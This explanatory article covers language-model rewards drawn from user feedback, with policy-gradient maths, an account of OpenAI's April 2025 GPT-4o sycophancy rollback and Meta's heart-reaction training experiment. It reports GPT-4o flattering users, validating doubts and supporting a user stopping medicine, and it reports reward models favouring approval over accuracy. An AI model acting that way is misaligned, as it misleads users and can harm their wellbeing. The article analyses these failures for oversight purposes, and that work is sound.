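# Rewards drawn from user feedback and real-world outcomes in language-model training

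## How a reward can be read from the world

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. This makes the model fluent and knowledgeable but still a poor assistant, so developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something gives the answer a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

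Usually a computer calculates the reward. A program checks whether the answer to a sum is right, or a second model estimates how much a person would like the reply. A developer can also use a live-world reward, whose value somebody records from people, events or systems outside the training computer. It might depend on whether a user pressed thumbs-up, kept a suggested line of code or came back the next day, or on the result of an election. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

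Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post in a feed, were learning from clicks and views long before anyone rewarded a chatbot for getting a heart reaction from a user. Unlike a recommender, which picks from a catalogue that other people made, a language model writes the item itself.

### One pass of training

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each thing the model might do next. In the loop Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the software takes a prompt from a dataset, the policy samples a completion, a grader (whatever code or model assigns the reward) gives the completion a number, and an optimiser uses that number to change the model's weights.

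Suppose the prompt is a request for a Python function that returns the middle value of a list. The policy samples four answers. Two work and get a reward of 1, and two fail and get 0. Many algorithms subtract the average, 0.5, which leaves +0.5 for the working answers and −0.5 for the others. The update makes every token of the working answers slightly more probable after that prompt and every token of the failing ones slightly less. Training repeats this on new batches of prompts, for thousands of batches or more, and doesn't require correct answers written by someone else.

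In symbols, write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $y$. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, and the policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

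The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that makes the output $y$ more likely. The reward $R(x,y)$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over outputs sampled from the current model.

What the formula leaves out matters more here than what it contains. $R$ enters only as a number. The optimiser needs no formula for the reward and no account of where it came from. The same holds when the model takes many actions in a row and the world responds to each. Lambert writes the log-probability of a whole series of states $s$ and actions $a$, called $\tau$, as a sum:

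$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log d_0(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The term $d_0$ covers how the episode started, the middle sum covers the model's choices, and the last sum covers how the world reacted to them. Only the middle sum contains the weights, so the other two vanish from the gradient. A developer can therefore train a model on the reactions of a million people without being able to write down, even roughly, why any of them reacted. An outsider who reads the training code may also find no description of those people.

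The average in the formula is taken over outputs of the current model, which changes with each update. Data from the version being updated is called on-policy data. Some algorithms can reuse slightly older data by reweighting it, within limits, but they eventually need fresh samples. Getting these takes only computing time if a program grades them, but if the public grades them, the developer has to release each new version to the public. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes a company that, for this reason, sends new versions of its code-suggestion model to users throughout the day.

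One more part of the loop acts as a brake. Hard training on an imperfect grader can pull a model a long way from sensible text, so many developers subtract a penalty for drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train on

$$R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs. An output that has become twice as likely as it was in the reference model contributes about 0.69 to that average. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this costs about 0.035 of reward. The KL penalty is going out of fashion for some purposes: Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies the book, notes that the makers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and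 Kimi K3 left it out, and adds that models overexploit rewards from automatic checks much less than they overexploit reward models. That reassurance does not obviously carry over to a reward that depends on what people happen to like.

### Three graders

The easiest grader to inspect is a unit test, a few lines of code that run a function on a known input and compare the result with the known answer. If the answer for the list 1, 3, 9 is 3 and the model's function returns 3, the reward is 1. As *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains, this kind of training replaces the reward model with unit tests or another automatic grader. The reward is checkable because anyone who has the saved output and the test can run it again later and should get the same number.

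Most qualities that people want from a chatbot have no unit test. For these, developers pay annotators to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, then train a reward model on the choices. The standard version, which Lambert sets out under the name Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

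Suppose an annotator reads two explanations of a tax form and prefers the shorter. If the reward model scores the shorter at 2 and the longer at 1, it estimates the probability of that choice at about 73%, and training on the example pushes the scores further apart. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers no annotator has seen. Much of the information about people's preferences is lost in this process. *Lecture 8* of the same course lists some of the problems: preferences drift during labelling, they vary with context and framing, and one number has to represent several qualities. Still, an inspector who has the reward model's file can run it on a saved answer and recompute the score, though not the judgements behind it.

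A reward can also come from a logged user reaction, such as the heart that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand gets a heart, that hearts cluster in some kinds of conversation (companionship, recommendations, personal writing), and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. Whether a reply gets a heart can therefore depend on when it comes in the conversation. If the model writes "Good luck tomorrow, you'll be great," a user signing off before an exam might add a heart, while a user who still has a question might just type it.

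Write the reward as

$$R = g(W), \qquad W = w(y, u, i, t)$$

Here $W$ is what the system records, which is affected by the output $y$, the person $u$, the interface $i$ and the moment $t$. The function $g$ is the developer's rule for turning that record into a number, for instance 1 for a heart and 0 for none. The rule also determines how to score messages that get no reaction, which is nearly all of them when hearts are this rare. A zero can come from a user who disliked the answer, one who liked it and moved on, or one who didn't know they could react by holding a thumb on the message.

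An inspector who has saved every output and has the code for $g$ still cannot compute the reward from the output alone. No function $h$ satisfies $R = h(y)$, because the two users above received the same $y$ but one reward was 1 and the other was 0. Including the whole conversation in $y$ helps a little, but two people can have the same conversation and react differently. A designer can also change the rewards without changing the model's text by replacing the long press with a visible button.

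If the developer also kept a log of $W$, the inspector can redo the arithmetic and confirm that $g$ turned this record into this number. This check can't establish whether the record is true, or what the same person would have done at the same moment with a blunter answer. With a unit test or a reward model, the inspector can write new outputs and see how each one scores, which is the obvious way to learn what a reward favours. The inspector can't do this with a user's reaction, because nobody can repeat the original interaction with a different answer.

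### Four questions

Live-world rewards differ from one another about as much as they differ from unit tests. Four questions sort them:

1. Who or what supplies the signal?
2. Can the model's output change it?
3. How many actions, and how much time, lie between the output and the reward?
4. Does the signal reach the model directly, through a reward model, or only by deciding which version the developer releases?

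It matters who supplies the feedback, because suppliers have their own purposes. Annotators follow the developer's guidelines, but users do not. Han and colleagues wanted users' reactions for that reason, but it is also why some of those reactions are careless or hostile.

A model's output always affects its reward, otherwise there would be nothing to learn, but it can't always affect the signal used to compute that reward. Take a model that forecasts court decisions. The score compares the probability the model gave with what the court did, so a better forecast scores higher, but the output can't influence the judge. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train on events of this kind, which they describe as "independent of the model". With a thumbs-up, the signal is the approval of the person reading the output, so the output can influence it directly. If flattery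 works on that person, it raises the reward. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

The distance between an action and its reward can be measured in steps or in time, and one can be long while the other is short. A forecast is one action whose reward may arrive weeks later, while a coding agent may run fifty commands in ten minutes and get its reward at the end. When the reward comes late, the developer has to choose an attribution window, the period in which an event still counts towards an earlier output. A return visit the next day might count, for example, and one the next month might not. When there are many steps, credit has to be divided among them, and several common algorithms give every token in the run the same share regardless of which steps deserve it, as Lambert explains. Agentic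 training rewards a model for the result of a series of actions taken with tools, so for an inspector who wants to tell tools from agents, the question of distance is probably the most important of the four.

A signal can shape a model by three routes. It can go straight into the formula as $R$. It can also train a reward model, which then supplies $R$. Meta did this with its hearts, which gave it a score that could be recomputed, but the score was a prediction of a heart rather than an actual heart. Or the signal can stay out of training and influence which model is released. This is usually done with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to one of three versions and compared how often each version earned a heart. Because random assignment spreads differences between people and moments evenly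 over the versions, a gap between the averages reflects the models themselves. A company that builds several candidates, tests them on the public and releases the favourite is selecting for the public's reaction with every release, even if its training code makes no use of user feedback.

### Why an inspector would read graders

People outside a company may want inspectors, meaning here auditors, regulators or treaty bodies, to examine its training code, data and records and find out what it trained a model to do. One reason is that some proposals would let developers build limited tools but not autonomous agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre would bar systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and would permit most of what he calls Tool AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he would permit an auction-bidding bot, which acts alone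 but is neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo, which is very capable at one thing. He still sees risks in tools, including software that learns from each person's responses how to hold that person's attention.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal these systems' dangerous tendencies. If they are right, an inspector cannot rely on testing the finished model and has to look at how the developer made it.

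The grader defines what counted as success in training, so it can suggest what the model is for. Code that runs three tests on one function after one answer suggests a programming aid. Code that returns nothing until the model has opened files, written to customers and closed a sale suggests an agent. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine reward signals, reward models and training environments, mainly to catch models that hide their aims. According to the proposal, a developer can protect trade secrets that are valuable only in bulk by keeping the data on its own machines, but network controls can't protect a secret that fits into a few sentences once an evaluator has learned it. A short grader could easily be such a secret.

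Even developers who publish a lot tend to leave out the reward specification. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a released agent typically comes with its policy and training data but without a reward specification that others can rerun. More generally, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

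*AI Agents Should Be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) focuses, as its title says, on what an agent does in use rather than on how it was trained. An inspector applying that standard would care much less about graders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who study how states could check one another's models, data and training code in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a verified technical rule may still miss its purpose. Even with proof that a developer followed the rule, an inspector may need a separate argument that the rule keeps out the systems it was meant to keep out.

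With live-world rewards, the problem arises earlier. Suppose an inspector with full access opens the file that assigns the reward and finds a line that looks up a log entry and returns 1 if it reads "accepted". The line could belong to a program that completes a programmer's half-typed word or to an agent that spent the afternoon negotiating with a supplier. In both cases the code gives $g$ in full, but the inspector needs to know about $W$: who accepted, what they accepted, how much the model had done by then, and whether it influenced their decision. Some of this may be recoverable from the surrounding code, or from the logs if the developer has kept them and has not falsified them. The inspector cannot tell from the line itself how much is recoverable, or whether it is enough to distinguish a tool from an agent.

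## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version's training included a reward drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout finished the next day. Complaints started almost at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, to curb the new behaviour while it prepared a proper fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

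OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it described how it trains and tests its updates and why it released this one.

Flattery was the most visible symptom, but OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, mention a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a reprint of a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, describes another user who asked whether they were one of the smartest,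 kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. In a more serious case, ChatGPT supported a Reddit user's decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). People were baiting the model by then and sharing the most absurd results, so these examples are a poor guide to how often it behaved this way in ordinary conversations.

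### What went into the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated it. The model first learned from examples of ideal answers and then went through reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. In choosing these rewards, OpenAI considered, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

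The April update changed ChatGPT's memory (which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations), the freshness of its training data and the use of user feedback, along with other things that OpenAI did not name. For feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not describe the primary reward.

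OpenAI also did not explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. Users normally never see the responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning, so they can't rate them. OpenAI most likely trained a reward model on past ratings, as Meta did with hearts. It may instead have trained directly on the replies that users had rated, using those ratings as the reward, in which case an inspector would need the logs.

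It is also unclear how new the practice was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward before, after collecting them for a couple of years. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI said it generally uses these ratings to teach its models. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose examples for the model to imitate.

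### How an added reward weakens an old one

OpenAI could weaken the primary reward without changing a line of the code that computes it. Suppose that training uses a weighted average of the primary reward $P$ and a user-approval reward $A$, where $w$ is the share of the weight that goes to approval:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,A$$

The numbers that follow are invented, since OpenAI has published none. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply that explains the flaw scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on approval. A flattering reply that praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.9 on approval.

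| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply wins once $w$ passes a threshold that depends on two gaps. One is the candid reply's lead on the primary reward, $\Delta P = 0.2$. The other is the flattering reply's lead on approval, $\Delta A = 0.5$:

$$w^* = \frac{\Delta P}{\Delta P + \Delta A} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 29\%$$

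A small difference in total reward is enough to reverse the direction of training. If the policy samples these two replies and the algorithm subtracts their average reward, then at a weight of 20% the candid reply gets +0.03 and the flattering one −0.03, and the update makes candour a little more likely. At 40%, the candid reply gets −0.04 and the flattering one +0.04. The primary reward is still higher for the candid reply by the same amount, but each update now makes candour less likely, and the effect adds up over thousands of batches.

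The nominal weight in a configuration file can be misleading. If the primary grader scored the two replies 0.05 apart instead of 0.2, a weight of just over 9% on approval would be enough for the flattering reply to score higher overall. So a 10% weight might be harmless or decisive, depending on how widely each grader's scores spread.

In the same example, two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose engineers give approval a weight of 25%. The candid reply still wins, by 0.70 to 0.675. Another team then improves memory, so that the flattering reply refers to the user's earlier projects, and the primary grader counts this as helpfulness and raises the reply's score from 0.6 to 0.65. Without the approval reward, the candid reply would still win easily. With both changes, the threshold drops to 23%, below the 25% in use, and the flattering reply wins by 0.7125 to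 0.70. OpenAI reported a similar pattern, in which changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, although it did not say that memory worked as it does in this example. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests did not stop it

Before a release, OpenAI tests a new model with questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also runs safety evaluations, which can block a launch. At that time, these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users get the model in an A/B test.

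The model generally did well on the test questions. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls sycophancy one of the most likely ways for such a model to fail and not very hard to test for.

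The A/B test also went well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, write that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations. Users then tried these in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

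Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues didn't see why it would matter. Return visits are known to have influenced which candidate OpenAI released, but nothing in the reporting indicates that they were part of HH's training reward.

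The A/B result was weaker evidence of quality than it looked. OpenAI counted thumbs among the measures in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether it earns them by being useful or by being agreeable. The random assignment presumably worked as intended, and people who tried HH probably did like it, but the result didn't show why.

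The warning came from staff who talked to the model. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the Times account, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem but had no measurement of it, whereas OpenAI's own account describes only a vague unease.

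Managers had to decide whether good metrics outweighed a bad impression of the model, and they launched it. OpenAI wrote that it did so "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was the wrong call.

When everyone got HH, its most vocal users hated it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report immediate complaints of absurd flattery. These complaints are consistent with the A/B test, because a person can like one warm reply about their essay but be put off by the tenth, or by seeing a stranger's terrible idea get the same praise. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, and OpenAI conceded in its post of 29 April that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users' ratings had helped to train the behaviour, and user feedback was also part of what OpenAI monitored over the weekend before it decided to withdraw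 the model.

### Head-to-head comparisons

GPT-4o's training also used another user signal, perhaps a more important one than the thumbs. In December 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, described an internal shift towards training on users' feedback in place of professionals' evaluations. The method was known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to a passage from the article quoted on the website ziyunli. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses to the same request and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI used a distillation of the choices in training. The Journal's sources for this were people involved in the training.

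These comparisons are cleaner data than thumbs because the same person judges both responses at the same moment, so the choice is better evidence about the text. It still doesn't show whether the person chose the more useful answer or the more pleasing one. In another invented case, 60 of every 100 users pick the warmer of two answers. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits those choices scores the warmer answer about 0.4 higher, since $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Unless the reward model also receives information about each user, it gives warmth the same advantage when the model is talking to the other 40.

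According to the passage that ziyunli quotes, prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did very well with users. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. To Vima's reprint of the later Journal article reports that people involved in the training said GPT-4o helped produce large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

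GPT-4o had become sycophantic before the April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that these included GG, the late March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. The company chose GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

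### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. It did not publish the weights of its rewards or an ablation, an experiment in which researchers retrain the model with one ingredient removed. Testing every combination of even the three changes it named would mean training eight versions of the model and measuring the sycophancy of each.

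OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. This is only weak evidence that no single change was to blame, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy at the time. A new reward that made the model much more flattering but caused no other problems could also have looked beneficial.

Journalists have written with more confidence. According to the Times, teams went through the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Schechner and colleagues write that the shift to user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Both articles draw on people inside OpenAI, who may well have seen unpublished results, but neither gives a measurement that an outsider could check.

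The timing suggests that the thumbs ratings weren't the only cause. If they first became a reward in the April update, they can't have made GG sycophantic a month earlier. The head-to-head comparisons could have, since OpenAI was using them to train earlier updates. Heavy use of user approval, whether from comparisons or thumbs, therefore probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the thumbs reward probably made it worse in April, though nobody outside OpenAI can estimate by how much. Meta's researchers later measured a trade-off between approval and helpfulness in their own chatbot, which makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't show that user approval was the decisive cause in GPT-4o.

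Linking later harm to the thumbs reward requires even more caution. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. But HH was on general release for only a few days, and for months after the rollback GPT-4o's users were again talking to GG or its successors. Such cases may well be evidence about sycophantic chatbots, but they are poor evidence about the thumbs reward.

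OpenAI reasonably defends thumbs data as often useful, noting that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Thumbs-down may be more informative than thumbs-up, because a person who presses it has often noticed a wrong fact or broken code, while thumbs-up can mean that the answer was right or that it was nice to read. A developer could keep much of the benefit by using complaints to find failures and something other than approval to judge whether they were fixed. OpenAI has since done this in testing, using users' flags to select conversations and scoring the model on accuracy. When it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous one in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

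### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch.

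These measures concern what OpenAI checks before it releases a model, and it promised less about the reward itself. The LessWrong critique objects that OpenAI never committed to stop using "binary user feedback as a reward signal" and use it only for assessment. In its post of 29 April, OpenAI did say that it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In effect this lengthens the attribution window, so that a reply counts as good if the user is still satisfied later. The change would help with flattery that users tire of, but less with flattery that brings them back, and HH did better than its rivals on daily returns as well as on immediate preference. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, but people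 can also come back out of attachment.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating. OpenAI also tried to withdraw the old model, but so many users protested that it restored access for paying customers within days. In October the company changed the default model again to handle distress better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and achieved a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

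Then, in early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo, he asked employees to put some side projects on hold and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues read this as a call to do more of the training that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that training and could now have the benefits. The risk is defensible if the new sycophancy tests are good. In the invented example above, a developer who can measure flattery can raise the weight on approval until just before the candid reply starts to lose. Without that measurement, the developer learns where the limit is only after exceeding it, as OpenAI seems to have done in April.

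OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure is itself a user signal, and it depended heavily on the interface, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat, according to To Vima's reprint. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. The remaining users were devoted to GPT-4o, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate it on their own computers through OpenAI's API, where it was still available.

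In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It mentioned improvements to personality, better support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The announcement is compatible with two explanations: designers could have made all of these changes after reading complaints, or training on logged preferences could have produced some of them. The difference matters to an inspector because users' approval acts as a reward only in the second case.

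OpenAI has been more forthcoming about measurement, though unevenly. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. It also describes a new OpenAI benchmark that covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress as well as emergencies. Outside researchers at City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce apparently delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

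At the end of October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its answers to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter, and its length-adjusted score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published those health scores in an addendum to the model's technical report. OpenAI's release note gave no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery, according to the technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae.

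## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Unlike OpenAI, Meta published figures showing how much weight it gave to users' approval and how the model behaved with and without that reward. In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew its update, Han and colleagues described an experiment on Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot. They trained three versions of one model that differed only in how strongly training favoured replies likely to get a heart.

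### Why hearts

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and connected with lasting satisfaction. To check the connection, they used logistic regression to compare new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each person had sent. For each signal, they estimated an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of staying change when the signal's share rises by ten percentage points. The ratio was 1.08 for hearts, 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If half of a group would otherwise have stayed, a ratio of 1.08 means about 52% would stay.

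A change of ten percentage points is huge when only one reply in a thousand gets a heart. It is the difference between a user who never gives hearts and one who gives them to every tenth reply, and those two users probably differ in other ways too. The second may be lonelier, more cheerful or already fond of the chatbot, and might have come back even if the replies had been much duller. The regression is therefore evidence about which users stay, but it doesn't show that a model that earns more hearts will keep more users. Showing that would require comparing retention between randomly assigned versions, whereas the A/B test that Han and colleagues report counted hearts.

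Even if the whole correlation were causal, it would promise very little. The most heart-seeking version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, and at the regression's exchange rate that multiplies the odds of staying by

$$1.08^{\,0.028/10} \approx 1.0002$$

### A model that predicts hearts

The team trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn a heart, using a million logged replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. At the natural rate, a million replies would include only about a thousand hearts, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore raised the share of hearts in the data to 10%. As a result, the scores greatly overstate the probability of a heart (they average about 2% for the baseline model, against a true rate of 0.1%), but they can still rank replies.

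The reward model is a small language model, Llama 3 8B, with its text output replaced by a single score. Given one reply that got a heart and one that did not, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran it on replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot and compared the average scores with changes in how often live users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95, so they suggest using the score, along with other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

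None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of what happens once a model is trained to raise the score. In the main experiment, the score still predicted live hearts fairly well. The average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

However accurately it predicted hearts, the reward model had two known faults as a measure of quality. It gave low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left the data largely unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

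Another possible weakness was that a log of hearts has only one answer per prompt, whereas annotators compare two. A reward model might therefore learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. When Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of paired comparisons by discarding one answer from each pair, accuracy fell by only about 3%. This suggests that the lack of pairs does little harm, but the remaining labels still came from annotators who had judged the answers. A user may send a heart for some other reason, such as their own good news two messages earlier.

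### Three weights, three chatbots

All three versions started from Llama 3 70B. The training prompts came in three sets, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote four replies, the reward model picked the best, and the update made that reply more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Hearts therefore made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

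Using separate prompt sets differs from scoring each reply with a weighted average of rewards. According to the team's description, the heart score alone determined the winning reply on the heart prompts. The helpfulness and safety rewards could offset its influence only through what the model learned on other prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
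| Live hearts, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

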